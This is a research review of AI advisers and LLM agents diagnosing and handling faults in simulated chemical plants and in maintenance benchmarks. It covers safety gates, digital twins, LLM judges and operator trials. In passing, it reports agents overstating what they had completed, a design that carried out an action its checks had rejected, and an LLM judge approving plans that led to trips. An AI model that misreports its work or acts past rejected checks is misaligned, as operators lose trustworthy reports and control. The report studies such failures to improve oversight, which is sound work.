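In the third case, GLM-5.2 was changing the product grade while the feed varied. It correctly identified the composition upset and switched on the trims at about six hours. Half an hour later it wrongly diagnosed the loss of a feed, and the setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper at 22 hours.

All three runs ended at the stripper, although every disturbance had begun in the feed. Automatic checks had approved every action the models carried out.

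### How far the results carry over

Several features of the test favoured the models. They could first try an action in a perfect simulation of the plant. The correct answer was always on a list of twelve. The scenarios contained no sensor or actuator faults, which are some of the hardest to tell from real process changes. The models could also switch on trims and overrides that engineers had designed for this plant.

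The models may also have been at a disadvantage because they acted on the plant as well as diagnosing it. Their own changes soon became mixed up with the symptoms of the fault. An AI that only gave advice would have this problem only if the operator followed that advice. An operator might also have refused the five needless actions that drained the stripper.

The test included no human operators, so it cannot show whether a control-room crew would do better or worse than 26 correct final diagnoses out of 39. It covered one simulated plant, and each model had one attempt at each combination of scenario and noise. Alhazmi's proposed safeguards, such as blocking intervention when the forecast is already safe, have been tested only in a small pilot.

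### Comparison with a simpler program

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same plant. Their only task was to diagnose each of 150 runs as normal or as one of five faults, using a numerical summary of 52 variables. On average, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 83% for a standard statistical classifier that Kim had fitted to earlier runs with known faults.

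Kim then gave the models the classifier's answer along with the data. Their accuracy rose to 77%, still below the classifier's own. The two sources made different mistakes, so choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 93%. But the models judged poorly which to believe, and in 140 of the 295 cases where only the classifier was right, their final answer stayed wrong. In one example, Qwen 3.8 mistook the changed feed ratio for a lost feed and kept that answer after seeing the correct one. These are the same two faults for which a production cut has such different effects.

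Claude Opus 5.5 never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but it never accepted a correction either. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every correction, but it also abandoned three quarters of its correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Kim told the models to weigh the two sources against the evidence, which did not help. Also reminding them of their first diagnosis lowered accuracy to 72%.

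The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples of each fault it would meet, which real plants can seldom provide. For a serious fault that has happened once or never, a language model working from a written description may be the only option. Where a plant has a proven diagnostic program, Kim's results are a good reason to show the program's answer directly to the operator. Argonne's PRO-AID comes close to this, since a physics program makes the diagnosis and the language model explains it.

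### Quiet faults and false alarms

Some faults show up much more clearly in the data than others. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested six language models on recordings from robot arms with deliberately introduced faults. In the hardest task, a model had to determine whether anything was wrong, identify the cause and give the steps to fix it. GPT-5.1 did best, scoring 21.5% across this task and a related one on tuning the robot.

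GPT-5.1 did best when the robot hit a rigid object or misaligned a peg, both of which cause a sudden jump in force. It scored zero on a missing screw, a loosening screw and an unstable mounting. It also recognised only 14% of normal recordings as normal, the same tendency to find faults that Alhazmi saw. The signals often contained the information the model missed. On a sample of simpler questions, a human expert with analysis software scored 96% on what the robot was doing and 98% on how it would respond to an event, while the best model scored 71% and 66%.

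These scores are low, but most of the models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better. The test also took many of its correct repair steps from manufacturers' manuals that the models could not consult. A model could therefore lose marks for not having memorised a manual, which an AI adviser in a plant could normally look up.

### Maintenance benchmarks

Technicians' questions tend to involve old work orders and equipment records as well as live readings. For *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 such tasks, based on four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. Some tasks involve diagnosis, while others involve forecasting or planning repairs. GPT-4.1, the best model at the time, completed 65% of the full set.

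Performance varied greatly with the equipment. The completion rate was 26.7% (4 of 15) on a further set of tasks about compressor faults in metro trains, but nearly perfect on 42 tasks from a system already in production. The production result alone would mislead a buyer about performance on the compressor faults.

Patel and Zhou's team also looked at how the agents failed. An automated review of about 881 runs flagged 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. A technician who reads that an agent has checked the maintenance history may conclude that it contains nothing relevant. The team addressed another problem by letting the specialised agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification, which raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

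Much of the trouble may come from how the agents retrieve data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, found that many failures on this benchmark involved invented equipment names, miscounted events or made-up sensor readings. They moved the records into a graph database, which stores equipment and events along with the links between them. The language model then only had to write a query, and the database did the searching and counting. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82–83%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company behind the graph database, so they have a stake in the result, but the finding agrees with one of Alhazmi's.

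The summary in Alhazmi's first version listed the target and measured product grades separately. The main model was asked to lower the share of one product from 54% to 40%, but it did nothing in all three runs and left the plant 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary stated the gap as a separate number, the model corrected it every time.

A good benchmark score may be a poor guide to how an AI agent performs on unfamiliar equipment. In a 2025 competition based on AssetOpsBench, teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks before the organisers tested them on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar types of equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 among the 13 teams in the task-execution track, which is indistinguishable from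 zero. The team with the highest public score got 73% on the public tasks and 45% on the hidden ones. With so few tasks and teams, chance could explain much of this. In the planning track, where 20 teams competed, the correlation was 0.69.

The most favourable findings come from *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026), in which engineers at sites using maintenance agents reported 25–40% faster diagnosis and fewer unplanned stoppages. If that is right, the agents save time even though they make mistakes, perhaps because engineers can check a suggested cause faster than they can find one themselves. But the speed figures are the engineers' estimates, and they don't show how often the diagnoses were correct.

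### False data and altered documents

An adviser can also reason correctly from false information. A sensor may drift, a drawing may be years out of date, or a technician may have recorded the wrong cause after the last repair. Someone could deliberately falsify a reading or alter a manual. An altered document could give the adviser false facts or contain text that the language model treats as an instruction.

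In Kim's experiments, a wrong diagnosis supplied from outside led models to abandon some of their correct answers in all five datasets. On data from a real semiconductor-etching machine, it overturned 6 of 23 correct diagnoses, while simply asking again overturned none. The wrong diagnosis was a single sentence of the kind a maintenance log might easily contain.

Better physical evidence gave the models some protection against wrong advice. In tests on vibrating bearings, Kim told the models which frequencies to expect from damage to each part and how strongly each was present. Among cases that a model could diagnose with or without this information, the share it misdiagnosed after wrong advice fell by about 25 percentage points on average. Merely grouping the Tennessee Eastman measurements by subsystem had no clear benefit.

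Comparing instruments, as Alhazmi's summary does, can reveal one false reading. But it will miss a change that shifts both readings equally, which could happen if both pass through the same faulty or compromised computer. A technician can bypass that computer by reading a gauge on the equipment itself. Misra and colleagues therefore count a recommendation to hold, verify or escalate as a valid answer when the evidence is suspect.

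An adviser's own guesses can also contaminate its records. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's system uses a language model to fill gaps in the database, such as the ways an unlisted type of motor can fail, and labels each entry it adds as model-generated. Without the label, a wrong guess made this year could be mistaken next year for part of the plant's documentation.

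## Can harmful advice follow a correct diagnosis, and do automatic checks catch it?

An AI adviser can have the correct diagnosis and still recommend the wrong action. *From Detection to Action* gives clear evidence of this because its test software gave the language models the diagnosis. In one scenario, a simulated plant had to empty three tanks into a fourth while its main pump was failing, and the right response was to use only the bypass pump. GPT-4o-mini turned on the bypass pump but often started the failing main pump as well, and only 5 of its 10 runs succeeded, even with retries. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 10.

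Misra and colleagues therefore judge the action separately from the diagnosis, which gives four combinations. The examples in this table use the reactor from the previous section, which is overheating because its cooling valve is stuck nearly closed.

| | Unacceptable action | Acceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | Names the stuck valve, but recommends full production while a technician frees it | Names the stuck valve and recommends cutting the feed until a technician frees it |
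| Wrong or incomplete diagnosis | Blames a faulty thermometer and recommends ignoring the alarm | Suspects fouling, but recommends cutting the feed and checking the cooling water flow |

Misra and colleagues call the top-left combination a hidden action failure. A test that scored only the diagnosis would pass it. The same test would fail the bottom-right answer, although that advice protects the reactor. Cutting the feed reduces the heat whether the valve has stuck or the surface has fouled, and the flow reading will show which fault occurred.

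When the cause is uncertain, the right advice is often to hold (leave the plant as it is), verify (check a reading or a piece of equipment before acting) or escalate (pass the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge, or move to a safe shutdown). None of these depends on picking the right fault from the list, but they can still be unsafe. If an adviser recommends holding after the reflux pump fails, the plant will trip within seven minutes. ADMITBench accepts these answers only where the evidence or the adviser's authority is too weak for anything stronger.

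### The five gates

To apply ADMITBench, an engineer first writes a plant profile, a set of files that describe the plant's equipment, hazards, procedures and limits. The adviser's recommendation goes into a structured record with the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence for it, the checks already made and the way to undo the action. Software then puts the record through five gates:

1. Record. The required entries must be present and must match the profile. A recommendation to open a valve that does not exist fails here.
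2. Evidence. The readings behind the recommendation must be available, up to date and consistent with the state of the plant. A model cannot make a suspect flow meter acceptable by describing it as reliable.
3. Hazard. The record must identify the danger that matters for the decision. It need not contain a full diagnosis, so "the reactor is losing cooling" may be enough to justify cutting the feed.
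4. Authority and procedure. The adviser must have permission to propose the action, and the steps that come before it must be complete. In one of the test cases, set on a distillation column, the AI has no authority to change the plant directly, so the correct answer is to escalate.
5. Predicted consequence. A simulation or a set of rules estimates what the action would do over a fixed period. The adviser cannot choose a shorter period that would leave out delayed harm.

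A record that fails any gate gets no overall score. The software scores the others by the formula

A = 0.15·E + 0.15·H + 0.20·P + 0.30·C + 0.20·U

where E, H, P and C are marks between 0 and 1 for evidence, hazard, authority and procedure, and consequence, and U is a mark for how useful the action is compared with other acceptable ones.

Without the gates, this formula could rank a forbidden action above a permitted one. An action that exceeds the adviser's authority but scores perfectly on everything else would get 0.80, while a permitted action that scores 0.7 on every count would get 0.70. Each gate is a separate requirement, so a pass on one cannot make up for a failure on another. For example, good evidence does not give the adviser permission to act, and a permitted action could still make a tank overflow.

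Misra and colleagues have published two plant profiles but no results for any model. The verdicts also depend on the profile, so a missing procedure or wrong limit can let a bad action pass. Vyas and Mercangöz, who also co-wrote ADMITBench, ran the first substantial test of the gates.

### Testing the checks on a simulated plant

The OperAItor trials use the acetone plant from the start of this report. A heated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a ten-tray column separates the acetone from the unreacted isopropanol. Vyas and Mercangöz simplified the chemistry, so the plant is a test bed and does not represent any real factory. The plant has 11 automatic protective functions, six of which shut it down.

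Of the 20 fault scenarios, ten have one fault, seven have two and three have three. In the scenarios that would trip the plant, each fault lasts at least ten minutes after the trip would occur, so an agent cannot succeed just by waiting. The simulation continues for at least an hour after the last fault ends. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant stop.

When the language model proposes commands, ordinary software first confirms that they exist and that their values are within the permitted range. Vyas and Mercangöz then compared five ways of deciding whether to carry them out:

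- No check. The commands go straight to the plant.
- A language-model judge. A second call to the same model reviews the plan. Its instructions are to consider whether the plan addresses the suspected fault, pushes the plant in the right direction, stays away from the trip limits and is proportionate.
- A digital twin, which is a simulation of the plant. It starts from the plant's current state and runs each plan for 30 simulated minutes, for comparison with doing nothing.
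- Rule-based gates. These are the first four ADMITBench gates. The software compiles its own record of readings and alarms for the evidence gate, and the model's diagnosis does not count as evidence.
- Rule-based gates with prediction. This adds the fifth gate, also with a 30-minute simulation.

After a rejection, the model receives the reasons and can try again, up to four proposals in total. If none passes, the judge and both sets of gates leave the plant as it is. The digital-twin version can still carry out the best rejected plan if the simulation predicts that it will do better than no action.

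The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the average time per decision in brackets. In the trials with repeated decisions, the model could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the event-driven trials, it acted once per fault, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

| Model | No check | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Rule-based gates | Gates with prediction |
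|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

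Every version, including those with no check, had fewer stops than the 18 that occurred without an agent. The best one saved $265,000 of the faults' $399,000 total cost, although about 90% of that total is the assumed charge of $20,000 per stop.

Misdiagnosis explains only part of the remaining stops. When the monitoring software first confirmed a fault, a simple rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano did so in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three had a true fault among their top three candidates every time, though in scenarios with several faults, one correct candidate was enough. Most wrong first choices involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a pressure gauge that reads low.

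The checks mattered most for GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions and for Llama 3.2 3B. With repeated decisions, GPT-5 nano had many chances to make things worse, and both the digital twin and the rule-based gates cut its stops from nine to five. In the event-driven trials, it stopped the plant only seven times even without a check. However, the two sets of trials also differ in other ways, since GPT-5 nano made the diagnoses in the first set and the rule-based program made them in the second.

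Llama's improvement from 13 stops to 7 looks like the strongest evidence for the gates, but the gates probably did more than block bad actions. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked model did nothing. With the gates, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in a structured record and getting specific reasons for each rejection may have helped the model produce a usable command. They cannot separate this from the effect of the gates, partly because the versions with gates also used a language model for planning.

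Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are small, and a larger one might propose better actions and gain less from the checks.

The simulation paused its clock during each decision, so slow checks did not affect the results. Mistral with the digital twin took nearly seven minutes per decision. On a running plant, that would probably have been too slow for the failed reflux pump. Decision times depend on the hardware, and GPT-5 nano with the rule-based gates took only 28 seconds. But any time the software takes also leaves less time for an operator who has to approve the action.

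A language model can take longer to make decisions when plant conditions keep changing. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had a language model control two small laboratory heaters and a simulated copy of them. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model was deciding, so its information went out of date and it needed more retries. Decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters, compared with 12 seconds on the simulated ones.

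### The leaking drum

One OperAItor scenario shows how a single permitted command can make a fault much worse. When the drum at the top of the column leaks, the amount of liquid in it changes at the rate

condensed liquid − reflux − product − leak

Normally, about 153 kilomoles of liquid condense each hour (a kilomole of acetone is 58 kilograms). Of these, 80 return to the column as reflux and 73 leave as product, so the level stays steady. The leak removes another 100 kilomoles an hour.

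At first, the drum therefore loses 100 kilomoles an hour. The level loop responds by reducing the product flow. If it stops that flow completely and the other flows stay the same, the net flow into the drum is 153 − 80 − 0 − 100, a loss of about 27 kilomoles an hour. This delays the trip but does not prevent it. The leak starts at 10 minutes on the simulation clock, and without an agent the plant trips at about 46 minutes.

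GPT-5 nano, acting without a check, lowered the setpoint for the drum level. This reduced the gap between the setpoint and the falling level, but it also made the loop respond as if the drum were too full, drawing off more product while the leak continued. The plant tripped at about 23 minutes. Operators of a real plant would have had 13 minutes to find and isolate the leak instead of 36.

The basic software check would not have rejected the command, since the new setpoint was within the permitted range. The rule-based gates might not have rejected it either. To change a setpoint, the model must cite relevant readings and confirm that the loop is in automatic mode and that the level measurement is sound. A well-completed record could meet all these requirements, because none of the first four gates calculates whether the drum will fill or empty.

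The digital twin does calculate this. In the same scenario, the version with the twin reduced production and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The temperature loop then reduced the reflux, which left more liquid in the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended. It produced less acetone, though, and the acetone was less pure because the top tray was hotter.

Vyas and Mercangöz do not report whether GPT-5 nano had correctly diagnosed the leak before it lowered the setpoint, so the bad advice may not have followed a correct diagnosis. They found that more information was not enough to prevent this kind of error. They reran six scenarios that had ended in stops, using GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and added details of the control loops, an operating manual or descriptions of how the process behaves. In several trials both models still proposed more reflux while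 the drum was draining, although reflux comes out of that drum. The best result in any version of this test was four of twelve runs without a stop.

### When no single action works

Sometimes no corrective action is good enough. Four of the 20 scenarios include a loss of cooling in the condenser, either alone or with other faults. In the simulation, the heat that the condenser can remove is

Q = K·u·η·(T_top − T_water)

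where K is a constant for the size of the condenser, u is the opening of the cooling water valve, η is the effectiveness of the cooling, and the temperatures are those of the column's top tray and the cooling water.

The valve is normally about 60% open, and the fault reduces η to 0.2. Assuming η is normally 1 and the temperatures do not change, opening the valve fully gives (1.0 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 1.0), or a third of the normal cooling. The condenser would then produce about 51 kilomoles of liquid an hour, but the reflux alone takes 80. The drum would empty even if no product left it, and uncondensed vapour would raise the pressure in the column. With no other fault, the plant trips 13 minutes after the cooling fails. In the scenarios with several faults, it trips 9 to 10 minutes after the first fault.

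Vyas and Mercangöz simulated the permitted actions one at a time for these four scenarios: starting standby pumps, changing the production rate, opening the reactor's emergency vent, turning on its emergency cooling, and changing the temperature setpoints at the top and bottom of the column. None of these actions kept the plant within its limits, so the correct answer was to escalate. They did not rule out that a combination of actions could work, and a real crew might find one.

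The main trials had no way to credit that answer, because the agents' list of commands had no option to call for help or begin a planned shutdown. An agent could only try something or do nothing, and a trip counted as a plant stop either way. If no combination of actions works, four stops is the best possible result, and the versions with five stops came close to it. If an adviser in a real control room recognised these cases early, the crew could use the remaining minutes to shut the plant down in a controlled way.

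### What each check can miss

A language-model judge may make the same mistakes as the adviser, especially when both are the same model. If the model is wrong about which way a control loop works, a second call to it is likely to repeat the error. In the OperAItor trials, the judge approved some plans that led to trips and rejected others that might have helped.

The judge did particularly badly when the reactor's hydrogen vent gradually became restricted. GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint, which kept the plant running after it would otherwise have tripped. But these changes, like the chains of approved actions in Alhazmi's trials, combined to cause harm by upsetting the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran too low, and the plant stopped almost an hour after the fault had ended. Without the judge, the agent failed in the same way about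 nine minutes earlier. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test a judge based on a different or stronger model, which might catch more errors.

A digital twin can be wrong about the plant. The one in these trials was a perfect copy that included the hidden fault, but a real twin would have to get the fault from a diagnosis. Suppose the drum is leaking but the adviser diagnoses a faulty level gauge. If engineers set up the simulation with a faulty gauge and no leak, it may predict that a harmful action is safe, because it repeats the misdiagnosis the check was supposed to guard against. *From Detection to Action* also notes that a twin can only test actions against faults that someone has already modelled.

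A 30-minute simulation can also miss slow problems. When the reactor's pressure gauge reads low, the plant takes more than three hours to trip. For actions that take effect slowly, Vyas and colleagues propose that software keep comparing the real plant with the twin's prediction. A growing difference would show that the twin is wrong, but only after the action has begun.

Rule-based gates enforce whatever policy engineers give them, even a bad one. The acetone reactor, for example, absorbs heat, and its feed helps to keep the temperature down, so its protective logic keeps the feed running when pressure reaches the first high limit. If an engineer copied a rule from a reactor that gives off heat, the gate might require the operator to cut the feed first, even though doing so here would remove some of the cooling.

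Rules can also reject a good action because its records are incomplete or inconsistent. Most of the gates' rejections in the event-driven trials were for problems of this kind, such as procedure steps in the wrong order or evidence missing from the software's own record. This may be why Qwen3 8B stopped the plant one more time with the gates than without them, though one scenario is weak evidence. In a separate test with deliberately unacceptable proposals, the gates blocked 12 of 20. The blocked proposals included four attempts to bypass a protective function and six requests to use the emergency vent or emergency cooling without the required evidence. Vyas and Mercangöz do not explain why the gates failed to block the other eight.

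Adding a prediction to the rules led to more stops in three of the table's five rows and fewer in only one. This may be because the gate then rejects any plan whose simulation crosses a trip limit, even if doing nothing would trip the plant sooner. The digital-twin version can choose the plan with the later trip, which may give a technician time to fix the fault.

The prediction gate also rejects some plans that would not trip the plant. For an upper limit, it measures the safety margin as

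m = (limit − value) ÷ (limit − normal value)

The column normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.21 bar with no action, the smallest margin is (1.35 − 1.21) ÷ 0.35, or 0.4. A plan that let the pressure reach 1.30 bar would leave a margin of 0.14. The gate would reject this plan because it reduces the margin by 0.26, and the limit is 0.2. That is sensible if the plan has no other benefit, but the gate could also block a plan that accepts a higher pressure for a few minutes to protect the drum.

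### After a rejection

An automatic check can block a bad plan, but the model may still fail to find a good one. In *From Detection to Action*, GPT-4o-mini had to keep a reactor within its limits after the cooling valve stuck nearly closed. It succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs. In the other 6, the simulation kept rejecting its proposals until the model ran out of retries. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 10, usually after about two rejections. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the model which limit it would break, by how much, and which valve or pump is responsible, since a rejection alone gives it little information for correcting the plan.

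The system also needs a safe response for when the retries run out. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an early design that was supposed to hand over to a safety system at that point, but the version tested on a simulated mixing plant carried out the last rejected action. OperAItor's judge and gates take no action instead, which avoids harm from a bad command but does nothing about the fault. For an adviser, the equivalent is to report to the operator that it has found no acceptable action and how long the plant has left.

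## Does step-by-step guidance help operators, and what does it cost them?

When an adviser does find an acceptable action, the operator usually needs more than the name of the fault. In one simulated plant, a tank supplies methanol to a process that makes formaldehyde. A pump draws the liquid out, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls and the tank can implode. An operator who learns only that the main nitrogen supply has failed must still find the backup, remember that it starts slowly, and protect the tank in the meantime. An adviser could set this out in three steps:

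1. Switch to the backup nitrogen supply.
2. Cut the pump's power by a quarter while the backup starts.
3. After two minutes, return the pump to automatic control.

The steps save time, but they are correct only if the pump starts at normal power, the backup is available, the operator follows the order, and nitrogen arrives within two minutes. A list that was correct when the adviser wrote it can therefore be wrong when the operator uses it. Suppose the operator had already cut the power by a quarter before reading the list. Step 2 would leave the pump at 0.75 × 0.75, or 56% of its normal power, and the rest of the plant would run short of methanol. Or suppose the backup valve sticks after step 1. At step 3 the pump would again draw methanol at the full rate from a tank receiving no nitrogen, and the pressure would fall faster.

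Better wording would prevent both mistakes. "Set the pump to 75% of normal power" has the same result however often the operator does it. "Return the pump to automatic once the tank pressure is normal" depends on a pressure reading instead of the time. The adviser would still have to monitor the plant and withdraw any step that no longer applies.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

The tank comes from experiments by researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and several partners. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. After an hour of training, they ran a simulated plant with 80 alarms through three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes.

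In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. In the third and hardest, a temperature controller fails further down the plant, the manual control for the cooling water fails too, and the operator faces a flood of alarms. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a technician makes the repair.

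The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 23, each with one more aid than the last:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked | Paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes |

The procedures had the same content on paper and on screen. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six steps, two each for finding the problem, correcting it and checking the result. The AI aid showed a shorter list, with only the actions it selected as necessary at that moment.

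### How the aid chose its steps

The aid was not a language model. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built it from an influence diagram, a network that links readings, faults, possible actions and their consequences by probabilities. To detect a fault, the program checks whether the readings fit together. For two readings a and b, it calculates

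conflict = log [ P(a) × P(b) ÷ P(a and b) ]

Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 95% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, but the two occur together only 1% of the time. The bracket is 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or 4.75, and its logarithm is positive, which indicates a conflict. The program then adds a possible fault to the calculation. If the control fails 1% of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.9% of the time, the bracket drops to about 0.05 and its logarithm becomes negative. The fault explains the readings, so the program adopts it as the diagnosis.

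To choose an action, the program looks up to ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and calculates

expected value of an action = Σ (value of each outcome × its probability)

Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. At that cost, an action that lowers the chance of an explosion from 2% to 0.5% is worth $15,000. When pressure control fails, the diagram recommends a range for the nitrogen flow, 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, gives an exact value of 5.6. The operator sees the exact value only if it lies inside the range.

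This design lets the list change as the plant's condition changes. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the aid first diagnoses a fault in the automatic control, because both faults produce the same early readings. Ten seconds later the flow is still too low, so the aid changes its diagnosis and recommends switching to the backup supply and reducing pump power until the backup is running. But the test was easy in one respect, because the aid's designers had modelled these three scenarios in advance. For the third, they built a separate model that covers little else.

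### Faster action, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the AI group with the group that had only on-screen procedures. The two groups had 46 to 48 people in total, depending on the paper, and the timings come from 21 people in each group. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Scenario | First action, no AI | First action, with AI | Response time, no AI | Response time, with AI |
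|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3. Temperature control fails | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The first action is switching the affected control from automatic to manual. In the first two scenarios, the AI group did this about three minutes sooner, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the second scenario, the group also switched to the backup supply more than three minutes sooner. The other differences in the table could be due to chance.

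Some of the gain may have come from early warning rather than from the steps. The aid could report a developing fault before the first alarm, while operators without the aid had to wait for the alarm and then find the right procedure. A fairer test would give both groups the early warning but only one group the steps.

The response times in the third scenario are hard to interpret. In the first scenario, response time runs until the last adjustment of the nitrogen flow, so a shorter time is better. For the third, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how long the operator lasts before a temperature spike, so a longer time is better. If the figures in the table use that definition, the AI group did slightly worse, at 680 seconds against 788.

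Acting sooner made little difference to the plant. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) ranked outcomes from a safe state, through air in the tank, to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, and found nearly the same results for the aided and unaided groups. The unaided group may have had enough time. In the first scenario, it finished its adjustments in under six minutes on average, and participants had seven minutes from the first alarm to save the tank. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report better "overall performance" with the AI in the first two scenarios, but that grade is based on recovery time, so it mostly measures speed.

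In the alarm flood, where help would matter most, the AI group showed no advantage in overall performance. The group's control settings were also less accurate than in the simpler scenarios, and participants strayed further from the aid's recommended values. These values kept changing with the reactor temperature, and participants who were also handling other alarms had trouble keeping up.

Ranking the alarms, a much simpler aid, did better in the third scenario. Fewer people in the group with ranked alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than in the group with unranked ones (p = 0.034, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 30). But Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two such results would be likely even if ranking had no effect. Moving from paper to on-screen procedures shortened response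 times in the first scenario but did not significantly change what happened to the plant in any of the three. The group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs.

### Workload

Participants rated their workload after each scenario on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The AI group reported less frustration, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other five scales or the overall score. Mietkiewicz and colleagues' claim that the aid reduced workload therefore depends heavily on the frustration scale.

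Body measurements give some support to the idea that step-by-step guidance reduces mental effort. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed data from 41 participants and adjusted for each person's readings before the first alarm or during rest. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the AI group's pupils were 5 to 9% smaller (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant difference. The pupil result is probably less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats each person's three scenarios as if they came from three different people. Pupils also respond to brightness, and the AI group spent much of its time looking at a different part of the screen.

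### Two accounts of situation awareness

The published accounts disagree about how guidance affects situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next. Abbas and colleagues list "increasing situational awareness" among the benefits in their abstract. Mietkiewicz and colleagues, with largely the same participants, describe a trade-off in which operators act faster but lose awareness.

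The experiments measured awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated themselves on ten scales, such as how complex the situation had been and how much attention they had to spare. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. During each scenario, an observer asked three questions about what was happening, and the researchers scored the answers. The AI group scored significantly lower overall and on two of the three parts. The results section of Abbas and colleagues' paper also reports lower scores for the AI group on both measures, so their abstract contradicts their data.

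The abstract's claim may come from a comparison within the AI group. Participants who accepted more of the aid's suggestions tended to score higher on the questions, as did those who found them easier to understand. This does not show that the aid raised anyone's awareness, because people who understood the plant better may also have recognised good suggestions more readily.

The evidence for a loss is also flawed, because the AI group answered different questions from the other groups. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers asked the other groups which alarm to check first and why a certain alarm had sounded, but asked the AI group what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Most participants heard their first question around the sixth minute, but some in the AI group heard theirs as early as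 the second minute, when they had seen much less of the fault.

Only the third question was the same for everyone: what will change in the plant now that you have acted, and why? It therefore gives the fairest comparison, and if the three scores are listed in the order of the questions, the AI group scored significantly lower on it as well. The groups still differed in timing, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But the result makes sense, since a person can set a flow to 5.6 without knowing how that will affect the pressure.

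This kind of loss may not show while the steps are working. In the stuck-valve example, an operator who expects the tank pressure to recover after step 1 will notice if it does not and stop before step 3.

### Where the steps broke down

The observers' notes show how people made mistakes even though the guidance was mostly correct. Some participants in the AI group skipped essential steps and failed to fix the fault. Several did not notice the suggestions at first. Some procedures included a wait but gave no duration, and participants under time pressure were tempted to act again immediately. Others could not tell whether an action had worked, decided it had not, and switched to a different and sometimes wrong procedure.

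Including the expected result in each step would help with the last two problems. For example, an operator who reads "Set the nitrogen flow to 5.6; the pressure should start to rise within a minute" knows how long to wait and what failure would look like.

Having both AI advice and on-screen procedures also caused problems. Many people in the AI group preferred the procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read them. Those who tried to follow both at once sometimes thought the two conflicted. They then tended to stop using the AI, and their performance suffered. A plant that adds an AI adviser will usually keep its written procedures, so its operators could face the same problem. The adviser could reduce it by showing which step of the written procedure each suggestion corresponds to and explaining why it left out any steps.

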